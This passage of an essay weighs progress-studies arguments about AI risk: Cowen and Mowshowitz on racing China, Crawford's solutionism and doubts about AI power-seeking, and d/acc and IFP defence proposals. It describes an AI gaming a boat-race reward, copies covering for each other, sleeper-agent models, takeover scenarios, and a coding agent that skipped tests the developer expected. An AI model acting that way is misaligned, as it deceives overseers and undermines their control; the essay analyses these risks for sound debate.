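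Mowshowitz thinks this follows from a few general facts and doesn't depend on a detailed scenario. If people build something that is smarter and faster than they are and can be copied, he argues, somebody will give it a goal. Taking control of the future would help with almost any ambitious goal, so it will take control if it can. Very few of the things it might then do with the world would leave room for people.

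He also gives much higher odds than Cowen does to particular scenarios, such as an AI system that improves itself and wins before anyone notices a conflict. But he says he would be worried even without them. This matters because Cowen mocks nine-part arguments in his essay, where every part has to be true for the conclusion to follow.

The third disagreement is about prediction. Mowshowitz accepts that nobody could have foreseen fire's effects in detail, but argues that someone could have predicted that people with fire would multiply, master more of nature and destroy much of what other animals depend on. Similarly, an observer early in the Industrial Revolution could have guessed that industrial countries would dominate the others. A spectator who can't predict the moves in a chess game can still predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner.

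This is the best answer to Cowen's claim that no one can foresee the results of AI. It shows that a person can know something about the outcome without knowing the details. Whether Mowshowitz knows the outcome depends on his premises, above all the claim that a powerful AI system will have goals that conflict with ours. His arguments here are sometimes bad. For example, he says that most possible arrangements of matter contain nothing we value, so anyone truly agnostic should expect the worst. Like the long list of alien scenarios, this argument gets a probability by counting possibilities. But developers don't pick an arrangement of matter at random. They train systems on human writing and keep the ones whose behaviour they like. This may not be enough to make a superintelligence safe, but it makes random arrangements a poor guide to the outcome.

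Mowshowitz says he wouldn't board the plane even if he were 90 percent sure it could land. If someone told him that everybody would have to fly eventually, he would work on aircraft safety. This exposes a gap in Cowen's reasoning. Even if powerful AI is bound to arrive, people may still affect when it arrives and how well they understand it by then, so the end of the calm is no reason to build it as soon as possible.

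He also doubts that life has been so calm. In March 2020 the pandemic changed almost everyone's life within weeks, mostly for the worse, and within his lifetime people went from rotary telephones to spending most of the day online. This correction is fair, but Cowen could accept it and keep the rest of his case, which depends only on the claim that larger changes are coming.

### Racing against China

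Finally, Mowshowitz disagrees with the idea that Americans must go ahead because China will. Purely for illustration, he supposes a 50 percent chance that everyone dies if the United States builds advanced AI quickly and a 75 percent chance if China does. He says it might then be right to race, "with heavy hearts", but nobody should pretend that the 50 percent risk had gone away.

His example leaves out the chance that both countries slow down. Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if the United States races, *c* the risk if it slows down and China races on, and *s* the risk if both take their time. If *q* is the probability that China races on when the United States slows down, then slowing down is safer whenever

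*qc* + (1 − *q*)*s* < *a*

With Mowshowitz's figures and a risk of 20 percent when both take their time, slowing down is safer if *q* is below about 55 percent. If patience only cuts the risk to 40 percent, the threshold falls to about 29 percent. The calculation ignores what kind of world the survivors get, and Cowen cares a great deal about whether that world is American or Chinese. But the case for racing depends on rough values for all four quantities. Someone who claims radical uncertainty about the results of AI can't be confident that racing is better.

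Cowen is confident about only one of them. He says that no cooperation is available, which amounts to putting *q* close to 1. Mowshowitz thought this attitude would be self-fulfilling, because it would make the race faster and less safe. He also doubted in 2023 that China could do much more than imitate American systems. That doubt now looks less justified, since Chinese companies have released models that compete with American ones.

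In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young researcher who later started an AI hedge fund, argued that racing and stopping were not the only options. He compared the debate to the pandemic argument between people who wanted endless lockdowns and people who wanted none. He thought the better policy was to produce vaccines as fast as possible and take modest precautions in the meantime. For AI, he wanted a crash programme on alignment, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American government's effort to speed up Covid vaccines. Cowen already funds alignment research, so his essay is compatible with this proposal. The programme would help even if China refused to slow down, although it might not finish in time.

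### The demand for models

Cowen did not ask for better evidence in the essay, but he did soon afterwards, when he discussed AI risk with the economist Russ Roberts on the podcast EconTalk in May 2023. According to the summary that Cowen (2023) shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he said that people worried about AI needed to make a more convincing case. He also thought they were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of a risk that was far from certain.

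Cowen wanted a mathematical model of how AI would end the world. Epidemiologists and climate scientists publish models, so anyone can examine their assumptions and compare the results with data. Cowen complained that people who worried about AI wrote very long essays online instead. He urged them to write down their models and submit them to peer review.

This is reasonable as a request for clarity. Even a very simple model helps:

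chance of catastrophe = chance that people build superintelligence × chance that it has dangerous goals × chance that nobody stops it

If the three chances are 80, 30 and 50 percent, multiplying them gives 12 percent. Two people who disagree about the result can then find out whether they disagree about the technology, alignment or how well people would respond. Reviewers could also ask whether the formula leaves something out, such as the chance of several systems causing trouble at once.

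But the inputs to such a model are still guesses. Climate scientists have well-tested physics and more than a century of temperature records, whereas nobody has ever observed a superintelligence, and evidence that settled the matter might come too late to be useful. If Cowen is right that no one can foresee the results of AI, then no model could produce a number worth trusting, and the lack of one is weak evidence about the danger. It is hard for him to ask for a model that would change his mind while also holding that no forecast deserves belief.

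Cowen is also less strict about other dangers. He was willing to estimate the chance of a nuclear exchange. Physicists can model a nuclear explosion, but nobody has a well-tested model of whether two governments will go to war. It's unclear why a thoughtful guess is acceptable for nuclear war but not for AI.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. These guesses are not the model Cowen demands, but they make it harder to treat the worry as confined to a few bloggers.

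### From o3 to the alarm of September 2026

Over the next two years Cowen became more impressed with AI but no more afraid of it. On 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released its o3 model, he wrote on Marginal Revolution that he considered it artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks. He didn't expect it to change society quickly, because people would take a long time to learn to use it well.

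Cowen had already given his reasons that February in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025). He observes that the least productive parts of an economy tend to become a larger share of it over time. In the United States, the government runs or subsidises many of these parts, and he expects them to adopt AI slowly. In July he told a journalist that the stronger AI becomes, the more everything else holds it back, including energy, regulation and "human stupidity". He quoted the remark in *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025).

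If Cowen is right that institutions will adopt AI slowly, people will have more time to notice problems and fix them, which is a point in favour of going ahead. This argument applies much better to some dangers than to others. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise itself around AI, but an AI system could attack computer networks or help someone make a virus before then.

In March 2026 Cowen published a monograph, *The Marginal Revolution: Rise and Decline, and the Pending AI Revolution*. Marginalism, central to economics since the 1870s, is the idea that people decide by comparing what they would gain from a little more of something with what they would give up for it. Cowen expects marginalism to matter less as machine learning replaces theory. He points out that the engineers who built language models mostly ignored linguists and philosophers, and succeeded beyond almost everyone's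 expectations.

*Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), a post on the blog New Savanna, objects that nobody understands how these models work, so they can hardly count as a way of understanding language. The objection also bears on safety, because people who have to trust a system need to know how it will behave in new situations, even though a scientist may be happy to use one that predicts well for reasons nobody can explain. The monograph is also in tension with Cowen's 2023 demand that people worried about AI produce an explicit model, since he now expects economists to rely less on models of that kind.

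Tyler Cowen wrote in his Free Press column that a friend asked him in the summer of 2026 what could stop AI or slow it down significantly. He answered, "Not much." He was thinking of financial trouble. He accepted that AI might be a bubble and that one or more of the big AI companies could go bankrupt, but he expected the technology to survive, just as Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash. That is a good argument against expecting a crash to end AI, but it doesn't bear on whether companies or governments could slow AI down on purpose.

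People in the industry raised that possibility within weeks. Smith (2026) describes in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* how the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, accusing it and OpenAI of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. He added that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

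The same month, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). He still expected progress to feel fast, but wanted time for safety work to catch up. This counts against Cowen's view that going ahead at full speed is the only option, since the head of a leading AI company was asking to slow down. It doesn't refute Cowen's point about China, and Smith thought the Chinese government would have to become frightened as well.

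The change in mood was evident even on Cowen's own blog, where his co-author Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who believed that the Singularity, a period of runaway technological change driven by AI, had already begun. Cowen's response was cooler. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, reports that Cowen was challenging people worried about AI to make predictions that investors could use. On 16 September Cowen (2026), in *Wednesday assorted links*, pointed readers to a remark that interest rates on bonds would soar if the future really were all or nothing.

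Cowen does not concede in either the challenge or the link that anyone should slow down. Since 2023 he has conceded that AI will transform society, that it will do a lot of harm along the way, that extinction is possible, and that alignment research deserves money. He has not accepted that extinction is likely enough to justify a delay, or that governments should have more power to prevent it. In an interview with the magazine The Point, which Stanford's Book Haven blog quotes in *Tyler Cowen*, he said he had "never been convinced" that AI would rise up and destroy the world.

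## Jason Crawford's case that safety is part of progress

Jason Crawford takes the danger from AI more seriously than Cowen does, but he also wants AI development to go ahead. He thinks making technology safe is part of what progress means, so people who want more progress should want the safety work too and do much of it themselves. This argument doesn't depend on the future being hard to predict.

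In The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* (2023), Crawford argued to fellow technology enthusiasts that safety is part of progress. They tend to hear talk of AI doom as an attack on technology, and he asked them to consider the question as if there were no political fight about it. For most of history, fire, famine or disease could kill anyone at any age. Technology removed much of this danger but added new ones, such as boiler explosions, car crashes and radiation, which people then had to work on too. Crawford calls safety an achievement because it never came about by itself. It follows that a society that stops inventing isn't safe either, because it is stuck with the dangers it already has.

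Crawford develops the idea in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a book setting out his philosophy, which he serialised in 2024 and 2025. In a section of the fifth chapter, *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, he denies that safety and progress compete. Drugs would reach patients sooner if nobody tested them, so speed and safety do conflict. But people take drugs to be healthy, so a faster supply of drugs that might poison them wouldn't be progress.

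Crawford is right that safety is part of progress, but a regulator can't decide from that alone whether a drug trial should last one year or five, when some patients will die waiting for the drug and others might die from taking it. Cowen's theory of growth also left this kind of tradeoff unresolved.

Crawford accepts that societies are sometimes too cautious and sometimes not cautious enough. He thinks airport screening costs more than it is worth, for example, and worries that laboratories do too little to stop dangerous germs from escaping. Rare disasters are especially easy to neglect, because a country that hasn't prepared for a pandemic looks fine until one arrives.

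### Solutionism

Crawford calls the right attitude to such problems solutionism. A solutionist looks for the risks of a new technology early in order to fix them, while a complacent optimist plays them down and a defeatist stresses them in order to slow or stop the technology. For Crawford, the fixes include social measures as well as technical ones. Seat belts and air bags made roads safer, but so did driving tests and moral campaigns against drunk driving.

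Crawford also has a political reason, which he calls secondary. The public already worries about AI and wants action. If technologists dismiss the risks, they will lose credibility and other people's plans will be adopted. Crawford fears that AI will follow the path of nuclear power, where he thinks regulators stalled progress for decades. He would rather see it follow that of self-driving cars, which companies have tested at length and deployed gradually.

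That is good advice for anyone who wants AI development to continue, but its value doesn't depend on how large the danger is. Crawford turns to history for evidence that people can solve problems like this.

### How cities stopped burning

Crawford's fullest example is fire. *No silver bullet* (Crawford, 2026) lists 27 great city fires, from Rome in AD 64 to Tokyo in 1923. People used open flames for light, heat and cooking in tightly packed wooden buildings. Today fires that destroy several city blocks are rare, and an American fire engine with its sirens on is more likely to be answering a medical call than a fire.

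Many improvements together made fire less dangerous. Steam pumps threw more water than hand pumps, but they needed hoses and hydrants, and cities had to upgrade water systems that couldn't deliver enough in an emergency. Professional crews replaced rowdy volunteers. Fire grows exponentially, so every minute matters, and the telegraph, the telephone, the smoke detector and the automatic sprinkler each cut the delay. Brick and concrete replaced wood, and building codes specified how thick walls had to be. After fires at the Iroquois Theatre in 1903 and the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in 1911, people learned to keep exits unlocked and make doors open outwards.

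Electricity replaced open flames, but at first faulty wiring and appliances also caused fires. Insurers began to lose heavily on buildings they had thought safe, and some suspected arson. By the early 1890s they knew the cause, and they sponsored a testing organisation called Underwriters' Laboratories (UL).

According to Crawford, UL's engineers bent wire back and forth, soaked it to see whether current leaked, and considered what mischievous boys might poke into a machine. One toaster, which the maker meant to sell for ten cents, was in flames after six minutes. UL tested building columns in a furnace while a hydraulic ram pressed down on them with the weight of many storeys.

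Besides testing the samples that manufacturers sent in, UL bought goods on the open market and inspected hundreds of factories. Buyers came to trust its label and would pay more for products that carried it, which gave manufacturers a reason to pay for the tests. By 1923 UL had tested over 35,000 types of electrical appliance and was labelling more than half a billion items a year. Arson now causes more fires than either electronics or appliances do.

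Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth, because it has several layers of protection and one can fail without disaster. If a fire gets past each of four layers one time in ten, and the layers fail independently, it gets past all four one time in ten thousand.

Crawford explains convincingly how people made cities safer, but he doesn't measure how much each layer contributed. Some of the layers weren't really safety measures. People also wanted electric light because it was brighter and more convenient than a lamp, which supports the movement's belief that general progress makes people safer as a by-product. Building codes, however, were safety measures that builders had to follow.

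### Four ways of looking at AI

Whether this history applies to AI depends on what AI resembles. Alexander complained that people can pick whichever comparison suits them. In *Four lenses on AI risks* (The Roots of Progress), Crawford describes four comparisons without choosing between them.

The first lens is AI as software. All software has bugs, and they are harder to find in a program that nobody fully understands. AI developers should therefore expect some bugs to appear only after release. Such a bug may be a nuisance in a chatbot but could be a disaster in a power plant.

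AI is also a complex system, like the financial system, which can seem stable and then collapse with little warning. Even experts find it very hard to predict how such systems will fail.

Through the third lens, AI is an agent with interests of its own. Anyone who acts through somebody else faces what economists call the principal–agent problem. For example, an employee may chase a bonus at the company's expense. An AI agent might follow the letter of its instructions but defeat their purpose, or learn to avoid getting caught breaking rules that its developers wanted it to follow. People restrain each other with laws, reputation and limits on power, and Crawford thinks an AI should have no more freedom than a person and face at least as much scrutiny.

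The last lens is AI as a separate, more advanced culture or species. Western empires quickly dominated other societies, and humans dominated other animals, keeping some as pets, exploiting some as livestock and driving others extinct through neglect. In this comparison, the AI agent is far more powerful than the people it is supposed to serve. Crawford suspects that how much people worry about existential risk depends on whether they find this picture far-fetched or obvious.

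UL's methods apply well to buggy software and fairly well to complex systems. Laws and reputation can restrain an agent as long as the rest of society is stronger. They would be of little use against a superior species, so how well they would restrain AI depends largely on whether it could become anything like one.

### Whether an AI would seek power

In *What does it mean for AI to be “safe”?* (2023), Crawford sorts technologies into four levels:

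1. Nobody can use the technology safely.
2. People can use it safely only if they are very careful.
3. It is safe unless somebody uses it recklessly or maliciously.
4. Nobody can do serious harm with it.

Flying an airliner is at level 2 and driving a car is at level 3. Crawford places the strongest "doom" position at level 1, because it implies that even the most carefully designed AI would take over the world and kill everyone.

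A week later, Crawford (2023) argued against that position. The main argument for it is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a sufficiently advanced AI a reason to seek power. Mowshowitz had used the same idea against Cowen. An AI sent to fetch coffee, for example, will fail if anybody switches it off or changes its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. It could also do the job more reliably with more money, better hardware and more influence. If this is right, no goal is safe, and people can't count on being able to shut down a system that misbehaves.

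Crawford doesn't dismiss AI risk on the grounds that AI is only software, since bridges have no will and sometimes collapse anyway. He also takes seriously the many cases in which AI systems earned rewards without doing what their designers wanted. In a boat-racing game, one system got points for hitting green blocks along the course, so it went in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

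But he found no comparable evidence that AI systems seek power:

- Alexander Turner and colleagues had published a theorem about it, which on Crawford's reading showed little more than that it is better to have options.
- Researchers at Anthropic had asked language models whether they wanted wealth, survival or unchanged goals. Crawford wasn't surprised that models trained on human writing sometimes said yes, and didn't think it meant they would scheme to get these things.
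- In a game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI, the hiders learned to lock ramps away, but only after the seekers had begun using the ramps to climb over walls.
- Evaluators who tested early versions of GPT-4 found it ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

Crawford concluded that power-seeking AI was so far "no more than a thought experiment", and put AI at level 2 or 3. He thinks it would take extreme pressure to turn a harmless goal into a dangerous one. Bostrom imagined a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It keeps acquiring resources to recount the paperclips, because each count makes it slightly more certain that it has succeeded. Crawford replies that nobody has a commercial reason to build such a machine, since a useful one would understand that the extra certainty isn't worth the resources.

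This is the weakest part of the essay. Crawford's own examples, such as the boat that went round in circles, show that developers can have every reason to build a system with sensible limits and still end up with one that lacks them. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?*, raised another problem. Even if careful developers can build a capable AI that doesn't seek power, somebody still has to stop everyone else from building one that does.

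Later theoretical work partly supports both sides. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence, but says it may predict little about an agent without some knowledge of its final goals. Instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Crawford may therefore be right about most of the AI that businesses want to buy, but his doubts are least convincing when applied to a superintelligence.

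### People as managers

The eighth chapter of the *Manifesto* discusses AI at length. In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, Crawford suggests that AI could begin a fourth age of humanity, after the stone, agricultural and industrial ages, and that the world economy would then double every few years. He expects the change to take decades to reach most of the economy, because people will have to adapt AI to each new use.

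As AI takes over more work, Crawford expects people to move up into management. A programmer would lead a team of AI programmers, and eventually humanity would act as the board of directors for the whole economy. But he insists that people must actually govern. They should question the advice they get, audit AI systems regularly and replace the ones that perform badly. They should also let AI agents report dangerous orders, whether from a person or another AI.

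In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will do too much, too fast, for people to supervise. Crawford answers that AI can help supervise. One system can test the code that another writes, or look for flaws in its plans. Because copies of the same model might cover for each other, he wants society to use a variety of models.

This is UL's approach again with machines as the inspectors, and it should catch many ordinary mistakes. It gives less assurance that people will stay in charge. A board can dismiss a chief executive because courts and police will enforce its decision, and Crawford likewise relies on law enforcement to stop rogue AI systems. If AI comes to do most law enforcement too, people will need another way to enforce their decisions.

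### What he supports and opposes

Crawford listed the policies he supports in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, a June 2024 exchange with the effective altruist Clara Collier. The two agree on a good deal of technical safety work. Crawford wants developers to test models thoroughly before release and monitor them afterwards. He supports responsible scaling policies, in which a company plans the protections that more capable models will need. He also wants society better protected against pandemics and cyberattacks, whether or not AI causes them.

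Crawford opposes new government agencies for AI, especially any that would have to approve systems before release and might demand proof of safety. He also opposes licences for advanced chips, computing clusters or training runs, and the worldwide surveillance that enforcing them might require.

Crawford compares METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to Underwriters' Laboratories. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Jason Crawford on Progress and Risks from AI*, he also discussed insurance, subsidies and bug bounties (rewards for people who find flaws).

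Crawford's historical examples support compulsory rules more strongly than his policy list does. In 1937 a toxic medicine killed over 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to test drugs for safety before selling them. Carmakers developed the catalytic converter, which removes most of the pollutants from exhaust, because clean air laws left them little choice. Crawford points out that a law requiring tests doesn't specify how to do them, and that government scientists needed two decades to work out good methods for drugs. That is a reason to fund research as well as pass laws. His fear of an agency that approves nothing is reasonable, but it is a reason to design the agency well.

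UL also had the backing of insurers, who lost money whenever a building they covered burned down. Insurance could give AI companies a similar motive to prevent moderate accidents, but no insurer could pay out on a catastrophe that killed its customers.

### Coding with agents in 2026

In his 2026 essays, Crawford is more impressed by AI than before but no more alarmed. In March, he wrote on The Roots of Progress that it was now impossible not to see that AI would change the world. In 2023 he had observed that ChatGPT didn't pursue goals, though he expected later systems to. By 2026 he had three or four goal-directed agents writing software for him at once.

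Crawford found AI coding agents very clever but unprofessional. He proposed writing a specification for his first app, but Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, replied that this sounded like too much process. The app soon became buggy, and Crawford discovered that the agent hadn't been writing automated tests. He fixed this with standard engineering practices, including requiring the agents to write tests before code and giving them separate environments where they couldn't damage real data.

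This is solutionism on a small scale, and it worked. But Crawford learned what his agents needed by letting them fail first, which was acceptable because a buggy to-do list doesn't hurt anybody.

### When there may be no second try

People learned fire safety in the same way, but with much greater losses. Cities burned repeatedly before anyone worked out how to stop it, and builders learned about exits only after people died in a theatre and a factory. Crawford himself says this was a reliable path to safety, except that people had to die first. The strongest objection to his thesis is that this path might not exist for a superintelligence. If people lost control of such a system and couldn't regain it, no one could investigate the accident and revise the rules.

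Crawford first argues that people have become much better at acting before a disaster. Biologists voluntarily paused certain genetic experiments until they met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on precautions. Waymo tested its self-driving cars extensively, and Crawford cites a study that found 92 percent fewer injuries than with human drivers. Before OpenAI released its o1 model, testers checked whether it could copy itself to another system or would scheme against its users.

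These examples show that foresight is possible, but they are easier cases than AI. Waymo could learn from small crashes. The biologists at Asilomar already knew a lot about germs, and they also stopped work while they decided what to do. Crawford does not object to a narrow or temporary halt, so Asilomar, his best example of foresight, is compatible with pausing some kinds of AI research.

*No silver bullet* responds to some people in AI safety who, Crawford says, reject any protection that wouldn't hold against the most powerful AI imaginable. He grants that they have good reasons, since half-measures can create false confidence and some disasters may be so bad that we can't risk learning from them. But he thinks all-or-nothing thinking is counterproductive, and that people should accept every measure that adds some security.

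He is right that partial protections are worth having. They can stop weaker systems and human criminals, and may buy time to develop better ones. Whether they will add up to enough is another question. The earlier calculation about four layers assumed that they fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a chance *c* of some shared weakness that defeats every layer at once. If each of *n* layers otherwise fails with probability *p*, then

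chance that all the layers fail = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*^*n*

If four layers of protection each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, the chance that all four fail is 0.01 percent. A 5 percent chance of a weakness shared by every layer raises that to just over 5 percent, and adding more layers will not bring it below 5 percent. An AI system much more intelligent than its designers might look for such a weakness, unlike a fire. Using a variety of AI models, as Crawford calls for, would help, although models that learn from similar data may still have similar flaws.

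Another of his 2026 essays, *How to tame a complex system*, argues that people can control things they can't predict, as long as they know how much those things vary. Engineers don't know when the next flood will come, but they can estimate how high a hundred-year flood would be and build the levee higher. They need records of past floods to make that estimate, and no comparable records exist for superintelligence.

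A reader who replied to *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* on LessWrong distinguished optimistic from pessimistic solutionism. An optimistic solutionist thinks that almost any attempt at safety will work and that a few mistakes will do little harm. Someone can share Crawford's determination to solve the problem without believing either.

Crawford's approach is well suited to software bugs, criminal misuse and AI agents that people can still switch off. For a system that could permanently escape human control, he has to rely on his 2023 judgement that AI probably won't seek power. If that judgement is wrong, the protections must be in place before anyone builds such a system.

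## Steering technology and building defences first

Some people in and around the movement put more weight than Crawford does on preparing protections in advance. They think people can change the order in which technologies arrive, and should respond to AI risk by building the protective ones sooner.

### Changing the order

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom named this idea differential technological development, which most people now call differential technology development. It means trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that make other technologies less hazardous.

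He proposed it because he doubted that bans would work. If a technology is feasible and profitable, somebody will probably develop it, since the world has many independent governments and limited means of monitoring them. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for microscopic machines that copy themselves in the wild, because a single breach could be fatal.

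Governments and funders can still affect how fast each technology develops, and sometimes which comes first. In biology, Bostrom wanted them to speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

A simple calculation shows why the order matters. Suppose a weapon becomes widely available in year *O* and people have a complete defence in place in year *D*. If *D* comes later, and each unprotected year carries a chance *h* of catastrophe, then

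chance of catastrophe = 1 − (1 − *h*)^(*D* − *O*)

If the risk is 2 percent a year, a five-year gap between the weapon and the defence carries a total risk of almost 10 percent, and a two-year gap about 4 percent. Getting the defence three years earlier reduces the risk as much as delaying the weapon by three years. It may also have fewer drawbacks, since delaying a dangerous technology often delays its peaceful uses.

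Bostrom also thought that if a weapon was about to spread and no defence was ready, responsible countries should restrict the technology in the meantime, by force if necessary. He wanted better surveillance too, which would make such restrictions easier to enforce.

### Defence without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to build defences but distrusts surveillance. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responds to a manifesto in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called for renewed enthusiasm about technology. Buterin shared the enthusiasm but worried about superintelligence. He called his alternative d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

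A year later, Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explained why defence and decentralisation belong together. When people can easily protect themselves, small countries and free institutions survive. When attacking is easier, he expects a period of conflict that ends with the strongest group in charge, perhaps because it offered everyone else protection. He sorts the useful technologies into four fields:

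- Physical defence makes communities more resilient, for example through solar panels and batteries that keep working when the grid fails.
- Biological defence includes air filters, wastewater monitoring and vaccines that many laboratories can make.
- Cyber defence includes secure hardware and mathematical proofs that software does what it should.
- Information defence helps people judge what is true. Buterin's examples include prediction markets and Community Notes, the system that lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts.

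Buterin also describes what goes wrong if someone drops part of d/acc. Without the preference for defence, it becomes a decentralised version of effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Without decentralisation, it could lead to everybody wearing a recording device for the authorities. Buterin objects that the authorities can be a source of danger themselves, citing the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that Covid was airborne and the disputed possibility that government-funded research started the pandemic. Without acceleration, people give up the benefits of growth while whoever cheats gets ahead.

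### The Launch Sequence

The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that Stapp and Watney founded, has gone furthest in turning these ideas into policy. IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) collects proposals for AI projects that companies won't build quickly enough on their own, some to speed up science and others to improve security. The foreword, *Preparing for Launch* (2025), credits progress studies, defensive acceleration and differential technology development as its sources.

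IFP argues that the order of AI progress is unusually easy to influence. The same model can find a flaw in a hospital's software for an attacker or for the hospital, so a lot depends on who uses it first. Companies have some reason to prevent misuse, but they will probably spend too little on prevention because most of the harm would fall on other people.

IFP cites American successes at steering technology, but they are limited evidence for building defences early. The United States helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Only two more countries acquired them between 1960 and 1964, after John F. Kennedy had warned of 10, 15 or 20. But the United States did this through secrecy and control rather than by inventing a defence. Operation Warp Speed helped produce a Covid vaccine in nine months, but only after the virus had spread around the world.

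The security proposals are meant to take effect sooner. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) proposes using AI to rewrite 100 million lines of important open-source code before 2030. Much of this code is in C and C++, languages that let a program read or write parts of the computer's memory it shouldn't touch. These memory errors account for an estimated 70 percent of vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, and attackers can use them to crash a system or run their own code. The language Rust prevents most of these errors before the program runs. Programmers have known this for years, but rewriting by hand is slow, and volunteers maintain many of the most widely used libraries.

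A new non-profit would choose the libraries, translate them with AI and test whether the new versions behave like the old ones. Human experts would review the results. IFP puts the cost at about $100 million over five years, with $50–75 million from the government and roughly 30–40 percent from technology companies.

It estimates savings of about $2 billion, assuming that attackers exploit 0.5 percent of vulnerabilities, that each exploited one costs $4.8 million, and that fixing any vulnerability costs $3,000. Avoiding a vulnerability therefore saves $27,000 on average, which is consistent with the $2 billion total if the old code has about one vulnerability per thousand lines. Nearly all of the saving depends on the 0.5 percent figure. If the true figure were half that, the project would save about $1 billion, still ten times its cost.

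The benefit to security is harder to estimate, because attackers will switch to other methods, such as tricking employees. One of IFP's examples, a 2021 flaw in the Log4j library, let hackers into state government networks. As IFP acknowledges, the flaw wasn't a memory error, so translating the library into Rust would not have been enough to prevent it.

Another proposal is meant to catch an engineered disease early. IFP wants the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to spend $80 million a year on adding metagenomic sequencing to its existing checks of travellers, wastewater and patients. This method reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a germ that nobody was looking for, whereas ordinary tests look for a particular one. Early warning doesn't stop an outbreak by itself, but it gives people more time to use other defences.

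A third project concerns "sleeper agents", AI models that behave well until a trigger sets off hidden harmful behaviour. IFP proposes a government office where one team would attack American AI systems and another would learn to defend them. The office would begin as a pilot with the leading companies and could grow into a national security programme.

### Far-UVC light

IFP complains that Bostrom's version of differential technology development accounts for the risks of new technologies but not their benefits. This is a little unfair, since his definition covers beneficial technologies in general, though nearly all his examples are protective. IFP also wants to speed up ordinary medicine. It cites an estimate that a set of achievable medical technologies, including better vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, would save 3.6 million lives a year.

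Some technologies appeal for both reasons. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light with a wavelength of roughly 200 to 235 nanometres. It inactivates viruses and bacteria but barely penetrates the outer layer of dead skin, so lamps could in principle disinfect the air while people are in the room. Conventional germicidal lamps use a longer wavelength that can burn skin and eyes.

Clara Collier once told some effective altruists that the progress community might fund a study of far-UVC lamps, because ordinary respiratory diseases make workers less productive. Collier and Crawford recount that Crawford made the same argument on Twitter about two days later. Effective altruists were interested mainly because the lamps might stop a pandemic, especially an engineered one.

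In a hypothetical office of 100 people, each person loses four days a year to colds and flu. If a day's work is worth $300, the employer loses $120,000 a year. Lamps that prevented a quarter of these absences would save $30,000 a year, so even an employer with no opinion about bioterrorism should buy them if they cost less than that.

Stopping a pandemic is more demanding. Let *R* be the number of people each infected person infects on average. If a share *s* of infections happens in rooms with lamps, and the lamps prevent a fraction *e* of those, then

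new *R* = *R* × (1 − *se*)

The outbreak shrinks once the new *R* is below 1. To achieve that, the lamps have to prevent about 23 percent of all infections for a disease with an *R* of 1.3, which is typical of seasonal flu, and 75 percent for one with an *R* of 4. Lamps in offices and schools might be enough for flu, but people would still catch the more contagious disease at home and on the bus.

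The two groups can agree on research and on the first million lamps, but they may not agree on how many more to install. Employers have little reason to pay for lamps in other people's homes, whereas someone worried about engineered pandemics would want public money for them. The everyday benefit still greatly helps the defensive case, because it gives people a reason to install lamps years before an attack, and the factories that make them could expand in an emergency.

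IFP supports speeding up far-UVC but doubts that people could install it fast enough to stop the worst pandemics. It therefore also wants companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and screen for dangerous sequences. IFP thinks better defences might be enough in cybersecurity, where defenders can send out a software fix almost as quickly as attackers can use a new tool.

### Choosing the wrong technology

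Far-UVC is an easy choice because it is hard to use as a weapon. Crawford agrees that societies can steer technology, but complains that people praise the idea far more often than they work out what to do in a particular field. He thinks that without this work, the idea soon turns into a demand to slow everything down.

Bostrom's own forecast shows how hard it is to choose which technology to develop first. He wanted superintelligence to arrive before self-replicating nanotechnology, partly because it could help people build defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. His reasoning about the order was sound, and he warned that superintelligence had dangers of its own. But AI is now the pressing danger and nobody has built the nanobots, so following his advice would have meant hurrying to build the more dangerous technology.

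People can also disagree about what counts as protection. Bostrom put surveillance on his list of technologies to promote, while Buterin considers mass surveillance something people need protection from.

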